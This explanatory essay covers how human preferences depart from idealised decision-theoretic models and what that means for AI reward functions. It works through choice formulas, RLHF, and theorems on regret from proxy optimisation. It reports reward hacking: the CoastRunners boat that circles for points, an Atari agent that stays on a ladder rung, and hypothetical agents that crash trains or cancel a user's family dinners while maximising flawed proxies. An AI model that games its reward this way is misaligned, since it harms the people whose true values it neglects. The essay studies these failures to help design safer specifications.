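# Which departures from idealised human preferences matter when specifying an AI's values

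## Idealised preferences and how people depart from them

A value specification is whatever tells an AI system what to aim at. It can be a reward function, which gives each state of the world or each action a number for how good it is; a reward model, which a developer trains on people's judgements to produce such numbers; or a written document of principles. Most reward functions and reward models assume a simplified person. She ranks everything that could happen, her ranking is consistent and doesn't change, and her choices reveal it apart from some random error. Economists and decision theorists developed this idealised model, largely in the twentieth century, and AI researchers adopted it. Real people depart from it in regular ways, which psychologists have documented for decades. A designer can ignore some of these departures without harm. Others distort what a system learns about a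 person, and some may be part of her values.

Designers could instead write down rules for the system to follow, but when the goal is broad, the system can satisfy the rules without doing what the designers intended. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, whose only goal was its score, circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. The score was a proxy, a measure that the system optimises in place of the true goal. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost correct, maximising it can be disastrous.

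People also struggle to put what they want into words, though they are better at telling a good result from a bad one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems of this sort. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, go further and treat even a handwritten reward function as just one more piece of evidence about what its writer wants. So designers model preferences and let the system learn them from choices. Designers still face moral questions because, as Gabriel points out, they have to decide whose choices to learn from, and people can choose badly.

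An AI assistant that orders a woman's dinner has to work out what she wants. It has a year of her past orders and can ask her questions. She tells it at noon that she wants no dessert tonight, but orders dessert at nine. She tends to pick whichever dish the menu lists first. She avoids nuts, but often orders a sauce that she wrongly thinks is nut-free. She eats with her mother on Sundays, and when the assistant asks how much money it would take for her to skip that dinner, she refuses to name a sum.

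### The idealised model

Write A ≼ B when she finds B at least as good as A. The model puts four conditions on that relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them in this form:

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both, if she is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
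- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any third option C and any p, a lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C is no better than a lottery with chance p of B and otherwise C.

Completeness and transitivity alone let an observer put a finite set of dishes in order and number them, with higher numbers for better dishes. Those numbers carry nothing beyond the order. To learn how much better one dish is than another, the observer needs lotteries, and here continuity and independence come in. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

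$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

where the lottery L yields outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$.

Suppose the diner ranks soup below risotto and risotto below curry. We offer her either risotto for certain or a gamble between curry and soup, and we raise the chance of curry until she is indifferent between the two options. If she becomes indifferent at a 75% chance of curry, then risotto is 0.75 on a scale where soup is 0 and curry is 1. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, so setting soup at 0, risotto at 3 and curry at 4 would describe her preferences equally well. For the same reason, if risotto is also 0.75 for her neighbour, we can't conclude that they like it equally.

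The usual argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose the diner finds risotto at least as good as soup and curry at least as good as risotto, but strictly prefers soup to curry. If she has the soup, she will swap it for the risotto, swap that for the curry, and then pay a little to get the soup back. She ends up with the same soup and less money, and the cycle can repeat.

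Independence is harder to defend. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices on which many people violate it. When offered either 2,400 dollars for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. When offered either a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars or a 33% chance of 2,500, many of the same people choose the chance of 2,500. The second pair differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars has been replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options. Independence therefore requires anyone who takes the certain sum to choose the 34% chance of 2,400 dollars as well, and no utility function fits the answers these people give. Yet their answers do not seem irrational to many who have looked at the case.

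The four axioms are silent about time, wording and whether her beliefs are true. AI researchers who use the model generally fill these in with further assumptions:

- Constant discounting: a reward t steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value now, with the same γ (a number between 0 and 1) throughout. How she ranks two dated rewards then depends only on the gap between the dates, so the mere passing of time cannot reverse her ranking.
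- Stable tastes: the same utility function holds today and next year.
- Correct beliefs: she knows what her actions will lead to, or at least the true odds.
- Indifference to description: utility attaches to the dish, whatever the menu calls it and wherever the menu puts it.

Correct belief is a bigger addition than it looks, because expected utility theory doesn't require it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the chooser isn't given any probabilities, and showed that preferences of the right form determine both a utility function and a probability function. Those probabilities are the person's own, and they can be wrong. The diner who is wrongly sure that the sauce contains no nuts still maximises expected utility when she orders it.

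Few people who use this model think it describes people exactly. Some of its simplifications only leave things out (abstraction), while others, such as perfect consistency, are known to be false (idealisation).

### Two formulas that link choices to values

A perfectly consistent diner would order the curry every time it was on offer, and a single order of soup would refute the model. Researchers therefore add noise. The most common way to do so in AI is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better options are more likely and the probability of an option c grows with the exponential of its utility:

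$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta u(c')}}$$

The sum runs over everything she could have chosen. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If soup scores 0, risotto 3 and curry 4, then at β = 1 the three exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 54.6, so she orders curry 72% of the time, risotto 27% and soup 1%. At β = 3 she orders curry 95% of the time. At β = 0 she orders each dish a third of the time, regardless of its score.

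Jeon and colleagues offer one justification for the exponential form. If we assume only that someone settles for choices that are on average within some small margin of the best, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. Under this rule, the odds between curry and risotto, 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, stay the same whatever else is on the menu. This property makes the rule easy to work with but also easy to doubt. The formula also does not include a dish's position on the menu.

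For comparisons between two options, researchers use the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the reward, the learned counterpart of utility. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule from a model of perception. Each time she looks at a dish, she perceives its true reward plus a random error, and she picks whichever dish looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance that A looks better than B is exactly the expression above. With curry at 4 and risotto at 3, the gap is 1, so she prefers the curry in 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of comparisons. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)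 notes that economists call the general rule the multinomial logit.

An AI system uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If she picks the curry in nine comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting difference in reward between the curry and the other option is ln 9, or about 2.2. Her choices determine only these differences, so Zeng and colleagues need one option with a known reward to work out the rewards of the others.

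Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that standard practice fixes β once for all the data, which amounts to treating every departure from the formula's assumptions as uniform noise. Suppose the diner likes pasta and pizza equally but picks the first-listed dish 60% of the time, and the restaurant always lists the pasta first. The formula converts her habit into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, in favour of pasta. Collecting more orders would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

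### Learning a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. An IRL system combines a candidate reward function with a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. It works out what someone with that reward function would do, compares this with what the person did, and gives more weight to the candidates that made the person's behaviour likely. The early definition that Gabriel quotes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Later versions mostly replace perfect optimality with the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues point out that the system must also guess which options the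 person was choosing among, an assumption that is easy to miss. If a diner never turned past the first page of the menu, an assistant that assumes she rejected every dish on the second page will draw many false conclusions about her.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from comparisons, and developers apply it mainly to language models. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to those judgements, typically with the Bradley-Terry rule. In one comparison from Zeng and colleagues, concerning a professor's email about a late assignment, a polite apology with a new deadline is preferred to "Just say you were busy". Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a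 penalty for straying too far from the starting model. RLHF is no longer the only training that follows a language model's initial training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He also calls its reward signal a proxy at best.

The two methods use different evidence, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) stresses that both assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Any flaw in that assumption affects both methods.

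### The main deviations

A deviation is a systematic difference between how people choose or judge and what the idealised model predicts. The word does not imply a mistake, because the model provides no standard for what counts as one. The two formulas already allow for random error, so the table includes it for comparison.

| Departure | What the model assumes | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
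| Random error | She picks the best option | She means to tap the curry and taps the dish below it |
| Present bias | Constant discounting | No dessert at noon, dessert at nine |
| Framing and order effects | Description and position do not matter | She picks the dish at the top of the menu |
| Loss aversion | Utility depends on the outcome, whatever she had before | A man refuses 80 dollars for a concert ticket that he would not have bought for 50 |
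| False beliefs | She knows what her choice leads to | She orders a sauce with nuts in it, thinking it has none |
| Limited planning | She looks ahead as far as it matters | A driver pulls into the faster lane and misses the exit a minute later |
| Incomplete rankings | Any two options are comparable | She will not put a price on dinner with her mother |
| Cycles | Transitivity | A buyer prefers car B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks |
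| Changing tastes | One utility function over time | A child who hates olives buys them at thirty |

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, gave several of these an exact form. They began with the Bellman update, the standard recursion for planning ahead, in which the value of a state s is the value of the best action available there:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

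An idealised person chooses the action that maximises the expected sum of her immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, which is calculated the same way. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. Softening the maximum produces Boltzmann random error. Replacing the true probabilities of the next states with wrong ones produces false beliefs, including optimism and the illusion of control. Stopping the recursion after a few steps produces limited planning.

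Present bias arises because people discount steeply over the near future and gently over the far future, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic. In its simplest version, a reward t hours away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Suppose dessert at nine in the evening is worth 5 to a diner, waking up fresh at seven the next morning is worth 8, and k is 0.1. At noon the dessert counts for 5/1.9, or 2.6, and the fresh morning for 8/2.9, or 2.8, so she asks for no dessert. At nine the dessert counts for its full 5 and the morning for 8/2, or 4, so she orders it. If she discounted at a constant rate, by a factor of γ per hour, she would make the same choice at both times, because each time she would be comparing 5 with 8γ¹⁰.

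People can form false beliefs even when they aren't missing any relevant facts. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. No further facts about Linda could make this judgment correct, because every bank teller active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

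Loss aversion is hard to classify. Chan and colleagues model it by passing each reward through a function that shrinks large amounts and multiplies losses by a factor c. With c = 2, a gain of 10 becomes 2.4 and a loss of 10 becomes −4.8. But they note that a person who plans this way behaves exactly like a rational planner whose reward function is the transformed one. The model therefore doesn't settle whether loss aversion leads her to choose against her values or is one of them.

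All of these altered planners still take a single reward function as input, so the system can recover that function if it models the planner correctly. Incomplete rankings, cycles and changing tastes are more serious because there may be no single reward function to recover.

The diner's ranking of her options for Sunday is incomplete. She prefers neither dinner with her mother nor 300 dollars, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that, as it would if she were indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, where neither option is better and they are not equally good. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. But if preference means only what a person chooses, her preferences are automatically complete, since she has to do something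 on Sunday. An assistant that infers her preferences from her behaviour will always find a ranking, and after enough Sundays and competing offers it will find a sum of money that it treats as worth the same as dinner with her mother.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the ways people violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, and notes that they arise when different features dominate different comparisons. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. If a buyer follows the cycle in the table 70% of the time on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three cars the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although her choices are far from random. The philosopher John Broome would resist calling this a failure of transitivity. On his view, either the comparison changes how she perceives the car, and a full description of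 the option should include that, or it makes no difference to the car's desirability. This preserves transitivity, but the designer then has to know which features of the context belong in the description.

A person whose tastes change can still satisfy the axioms of rational choice at every moment, but no single function describes her preferences over the whole period. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. Suppose a diner gave up meat in June. If an AI assistant fits a single reward function to her whole year of orders, that function will give steak a mildly positive value, which doesn't match her preferences either before or after June.

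## When a simplified model of values is safe to act on

A model of someone's values can be false and still be safe to act on. Its safety depends on how much the person loses when a system acts on it, which in turn depends on the options available to the system and how hard it searches them. For example, no single reward function describes a diner who gave up meat in June, but an assistant that relies on one may still order her the right dinner most evenings. If the restaurants near her serve no meat, the model's error doesn't affect what she eats.

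### Omissions and falsehoods

In 1987 the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction (leaving something out) from idealisation (assuming something false). A model of the diner abstracts if it omits the colour of the plates, and it idealises if it falsely assumes that she knows what is in every sauce. O'Neill thought that critics who call ethical theories too abstract are mostly objecting to idealisation, since every theory has to leave things out.

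In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005), the philosopher Charles Mills used the distinction to criticise political theories, such as John Rawls's, that begin from a perfectly just society. Mills argued that besides omitting oppression, these theories present the family as ideal and falsely imply that women have always been treated equally, which helps real injustice continue.

Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, replies that a model is not itself a claim about the world. People draw inferences from it, and which inferences are sound depends on whether the model is meant to describe, predict, guide action or help people decide what to aim for. For example, a campaign's model may assume that an advert wins over undecided voters when it actually gets existing supporters to turn out. The campaign can still gain votes by following the model, as long as nobody treats it as a description of the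 voters.

This defence works for a theory with human readers, who can bear in mind what it omits. A system that maximises a reward function does not account for omissions unless its designers make it do so. Anything the function omits has a weight of zero, and the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the function includes. Táíwò quotes the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li, who finds it hard to tell whether a model omits a cause or falsely denies that the cause exists. In a reward function, omitting a value has the same effect as denying that it matters. An abstraction that would be harmless in a description can therefore do as much damage as a falsehood once a system optimises it.

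Scientists idealise for different reasons, and a reason that excuses one falsehood may not excuse another. Michael Weisberg distinguished three practices in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, give each its own justification:

- Galilean idealisation distorts a system to make the calculation manageable. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin considered this harmless as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace the distortion later. Using one rationality parameter β for everybody is a distortion of this kind, so somebody has to come back and estimate β properly.
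- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result. It requires evidence that the other factors make none. If the menu prints every ingredient, a designer can fairly assume that the diner knows what is in the sauce.
- Multiple-models idealisation keeps several models that contradict each other, because no single one serves every purpose. A designer could model the diner one way at noon and another way at nine. But the assistant has to order something, so the designer also needs a rule for which model it follows.

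These justifications come from descriptive sciences, but the idealised model of preferences also serves as a norm. Many decision theorists think a rational person would satisfy its axioms, whether or not real people do. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argues that supposed norms of rationality are very often idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience, much as engineers treat fluids as incompressible and ecologists treat growth rates as constant. If he is right, the gaps in the diner's ranking are not a fault in her, and a designer can't discard a deviation merely because it breaks an axiom. Veit (2024) takes this view of transitivity in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*. He thinks that whether a model includes transitivity should depend on what the model is for.

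Beck and Jahn point out in *Normative Models and Their Success* that philosophers have studied how descriptive models succeed far more than how normative models succeed in guiding people. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes one kind of progress, in which theorists relax the idealisations in their models of rational choice so that the models cover more cases. Physicists do something similar when they add friction to a model that ignored it.

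### Adding the friction back

A physicist who wants to know how fast a block slides down a ramp can start with a frictionless plane. On a 30-degree slope the block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. To put friction back, she uses

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle of the slope, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ measures the roughness of the surfaces. With μ at 0.1 the answer drops to 4.05, so the frictionless figure is about a fifth too high. On a 5-degree slope the frictionless formula predicts a slow slide of 0.85, but the real block doesn't move at all. The physicist can work out in advance which ramps the idealisation suits, because she knows the form of the missing term, can measure μ and can time a real block.

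How much an idealisation distorts depends on the case. *Idealisations in Economics* gives Milton Friedman's example of air pressure, which hardly affects a baseball falling from a low height but makes a big difference to a feather.

Some deviations seem possible to model separately from a person's preferences, since a designer can switch each of Chan and colleagues' changes to the planning calculation on or off. Present bias has a parameter, k, that experimenters can estimate. If a diner has a false belief about whether a sauce contains nuts, the designer can replace her probability with the correct one and recompute her order.

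The comparison fails when the designer tries to measure the error. Timing the block gives its true acceleration, but the diner's choices show only how well a model predicts what she does. Adding present bias to the model will improve its prediction that she orders dessert at nine. It won't show how much value she lost by eating it, because that depends on whether her preference at noon or at nine was right. Loss aversion is a worse problem, since she would make the same choices whether it was part of how she plans or part of what she values.

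To drop the assumption that rankings are complete, a designer has to change the structure of the model, because adding a term cannot correct it. A real ramp gets closer to the frictionless one as its surface gets smoother, but there is no similar quantity that, as it shrinks to zero, brings the diner closer to having a price for dinner with her mother.

Even in physics, scientists can't always reverse an idealisation cleanly. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, dispute the view that scientists simply put the missing factor back. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that the standard account is too demanding, but they identify at least three kinds of procedure, short of full reversal, by which physicists can still justify using a model. Similarly, a designer specifying an AI's values doesn't need a complete and accurate model of the diner if she can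 show that the simplification does the diner little harm.

### Regret as the measure of what matters

Regret is the true value that a person loses because a system optimises the simplified model instead of the full one. Let U be her true value function and Û the simplified one. Write Ω_k(V, s) for the distribution of outcomes when a system optimises the function V with strength k in situation s. Then

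$$R_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(U,s)}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(\hat U,s)}[U]$$

For a stated range of situations and strength of optimisation, a deviation matters if leaving it out of the specification pushes regret above a tolerance the designer has set. The designer also has to state whether the tolerance applies to the average situation or the worst one.

Suppose the diner cares about taste and salt, but the assistant's model includes only taste. The restaurant serves the first three dishes below, and a delivery service adds the other two.

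| Dish | Taste | Harm from salt | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risotto | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Curry | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Noodles | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Fried chicken | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In the restaurant, the assistant orders the curry whether or not its model includes salt, so regret is zero. With deliveries, the assistant picks the fried chicken, worth 1, if it uses the simplified model, and the noodles, worth 6, if it uses the full one. Regret is now 5, although the simplified model is no less accurate than before. A weaker optimiser does less harm. An assistant that chooses at random between the two dishes that score highest in its model gets 3.5 on average with the simplified model and 5 with the full one, a regret of 1.5.

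Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), defines two quantities for a system that finds the best available state. "Ideal proxy loss" is the regret just described. "Actual proxy loss" compares the result with how things stood before the system acted, and it can be negative even when regret is large, because maximising a crude proxy may still be better than doing nothing. Neth shows that finding and maximising the true function is worthwhile only when the value given up to do so, c, is no larger than the ideal proxy loss.

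A designer can rarely calculate regret, because she would need to know the true function. But she can assume one or more plausible versions of U and work out which kinds of error produce large regret.

### Leaving a value out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a person who always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy's value by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be the proxy's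 optimum.

In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy weights them equally and no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, a regret of 5.9 relative to the best state.

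Their main theorem gives conditions under which any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the person's losses grow without limit. Roughly, moving the world too far in any direction must either take more resources than are available or make the world bad for her, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Neth argues that these conditions are too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, a regret of 2.4. This is worse than starting with 3 of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, because there was less beauty to lose. The theorem's condition on trade-offs holds, but in the second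 case optimising the proxy does no harm relative to the start. The same condition excludes any value function with a floor, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

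Designers can check this condition. The diner won't put a price on Sunday dinner with her mother, and the easiest way to handle a value without a price is to leave it out of the reward function. If she sees her mother now, and no improvement in food or saving of money would make up for never seeing her, Actual Balance holds, and an assistant with enough control over her calendar would eventually cancel every Sunday dinner. Omitting her preference for a table by the window would pass the check if better food could make up for losing the table.

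Neth's results concern the long run, and they assume that nothing except the optimiser changes the world. A designer can't use them to predict how soon the damage starts.

### Keeping every value and getting the weights wrong

Many simplifications keep every feature but represent it in a simpler form. For example, a proxy might add up happiness and beauty when nobody knows the correct weights. Neth acknowledges such cases as a limitation of the model. Most idealised models of preferences simplify in this way, for instance by including both dessert and health but assuming the wrong discounting between them.

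In Neth's example, giving a value the wrong weight does less damage than leaving it out. If the proxy gives beauty twice its proper weight relative to happiness, regret is only 0.17. At ten times the proper weight, regret rises to 1.6, which is still below the 2.4 that results when the proxy ignores one of the two.

But the result depends on the shape of the trade-off. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider people who value amounts a and b of two attributes at 2a + b, and an agent that maximises a + 2b. If a and b can be any non-negative amounts that add up to 10, people would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them. The agent chooses 10 of b, worth only 10 to them. When the trade-off is linear like this, the agent chooses none of the attribute people prefer as soon as its weights favour the other one.

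Cross and colleagues prove a general version for proxies that increase with every attribute people value. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Optimising such a proxy can reduce human value to η or lower exactly when the frontier contains a point that people value at η or less. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant using a proxy that increases with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Some such proxies would make it serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. The agent still stays on the frontier, so people lose little if every point on it is tolerable.

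Their best-known result concerns accuracy. Let X be a finite set of states, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and suppose training guarantees that the agent's values differ from the human ones in at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function catastrophic if, as optimising power grows without limit, human value is bound to sink to its lowest possible level. They prove that when people don't value all states equally and value no state at a perfect 1, a catastrophic function can pass the test if and only if

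$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The proof uses a copy of the human values in which the state that people value least has a value of 1. This function is wrong about only one state, but the agent prefers that state to all others. If β is below 1/|X|, training permits no disagreement, so only the exact human values pass.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People want both trains to go straight. There is a delay if one train turns and a crash if both do.

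| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. How much harm follows depends on how hard it optimises. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe uses the same formula as the Boltzmann choice rule, with k in the place of β. If all four states start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

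| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Human value under the agent's function | Human value under the correct function | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A junction with ten switches has 1,024 states, so the test would have to limit disagreement to less than 0.1% of them. With twenty switches, the limit is about one in a million. People who regard many states as perfect can tolerate more error. If some states are worth 1 to them, and their values take at least three different levels, the threshold rises to (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|. For instance, if sending both trains straight were the only perfect state, a catastrophic function would need to be wrong about at least two of the four states. When the states form a continuum, Cross and colleagues find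 no safe level of accuracy short of perfection, because there is always a possible function with a very thin spike at the worst state.

The existence of such a function doesn't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that to estimate the likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce, which their model lacks. They describe the function with the spike as unnatural and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but they note that the probability of any given function then depends heavily on how one measures simplicity. The theorem does rule out a safety case that rests on a percentage of agreement alone. A designer who reports 99.9% agreement also has to explain why the remaining 0.1% doesn't contain the state that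 her system will seek out.

### Means that look like ends

The spike in the railway example is an arbitrary error, but ordinary learning can also produce bad errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case vegetables are a means, and an assistant that treats them as an end will keep serving them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream. Systems that learn from choices are prone to this mistake when they wrongly assume that people judge only the immediate reward.

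Marklund and colleagues built an example with three states to find out how much damage the mistake can do. An agent waits in a common state, worth 0 per step, until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state, worth −1. It can stay there for any number of steps or go on to the goal, which is worth a large amount M and sends it back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and the wait takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function assigns the intermediate step +1 instead of −1, because it leads somewhere good. The agent then earns 1 per step under the learned function if it never leaves the intermediate step, and only 0.21 per step if it keeps going to the goal. So it stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate step has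 the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They think two features of the example make such errors dangerous elsewhere: people can't return often to the states they value most, while an agent can return at will to states that are useful but unpleasant. They see the same pattern in a result from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

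The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing means with ends to be too strict for real settings. They leave a more general result to future work. Even so, the example shows that including everything in roughly the right proportions is not enough. Its reward function omits nothing and is wrong about one state by 2 points on a scale that runs up to 20.

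### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Since regret grows with optimising power, a designer can tolerate more error if the system optimises less. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks from the top share q of its options, typically at random, instead of taking the one with the highest score.

Suppose the agent at the junction with ten switches is wrong about one state out of 1,024, a crash that it ranks first. A maximiser always chooses the crash. A quantilizer with q at 10% chooses at random among the 102 or so states it ranks highest, so it picks the crash about 1% of the time. More generally, if all states are equally likely before the agent acts and it is wrong about a share β of them, the probability that it picks one of those states is at most β/q. However, a quantilizer rarely picks the best state even when its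 values are correct. The bound also limits how often the agent goes wrong, but not how badly. If the agent sets the switches every day, a 1% chance of a crash each time is far too high.

Neth suggests a strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which people let the system maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when true value starts to fall, build a better proxy and start again. They have to notice whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly. Neth admits that this can be difficult, because the system's effects may come late and changes in value may have other causes. People also need a system that lets them switch it off.

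Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the second, people keep updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that the updates require people to measure how much each attribute matters in each state, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

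### What it costs to keep a quirk

If dropping a real value is so dangerous, a designer might prefer to keep every deviation in the specification, even those that are probably mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues for something close to this in *The low cost of human preference incoherence*. He would rather include an illegitimate bias than lose a valid preference, and he thinks the extra complexity is a minor drawback.

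He argues by analogy with markets. If a government caps the price of bread and never updates the rule, bakers will make smaller loaves and sell more cake. Customers lose a little, but they still get roughly what they want. Armstrong expects a powerful AI to treat human quirks in the same way. For example, people fear terrorism out of proportion to the danger. An AI that had to respect this fear while saving as many lives as possible could introduce highly visible security measures to reassure people, and spend most of its effort on greater dangers. He adds that satisfying a quirk interferes less with an AI's other goals as the AI becomes more capable, because it has more ways to work around the quirk.

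A rough test using Neth's example supports Armstrong on the asymmetry. The test adds a third attribute that uses up resources in the same way but has no true value, and the specification counts it by mistake. The budget rises from 20 to 21 so that ignoring this attribute loses nothing. Regret is 0.13 if the specification gives the false value a fifth of the weight of happiness, and 1.0 if it gives them equal weight. The false value would need nearly three times the weight of a real one to cause as much regret as leaving out beauty.

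The analogy is weaker than this suggests, as Armstrong concedes. Bakers work around the price cap because their customers still want bread and will pay for it. An AI has no such customers, and it serves a real preference only if the specification includes it. An AI ingenious enough to work around a quirk will also find any gap left by an omitted preference. One commenter on his post worried that an AI would work around real preferences as well as biases.

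Armstrong also limits his claim to rules that a government makes once. A government that kept adding rules about the size and quality of loaves, and then about cake, could impose large losses. A system that keeps relearning its user's habits from her latest choices may cause similar losses, because each time it works around one quirk, it can learn a new one from her reaction.

Marklund's example is a more direct problem, because the reward function adds credit for a state that people don't value for its own sake. Even when that credit is as little as 0.2 and the goal is worth 20, the agent never reaches the goal again. A mistaken preference does little harm when satisfying it uses few resources and leaves the system free to pursue everything else, but it becomes very harmful when the system can collect the reward for it repeatedly instead of pursuing the real goal.

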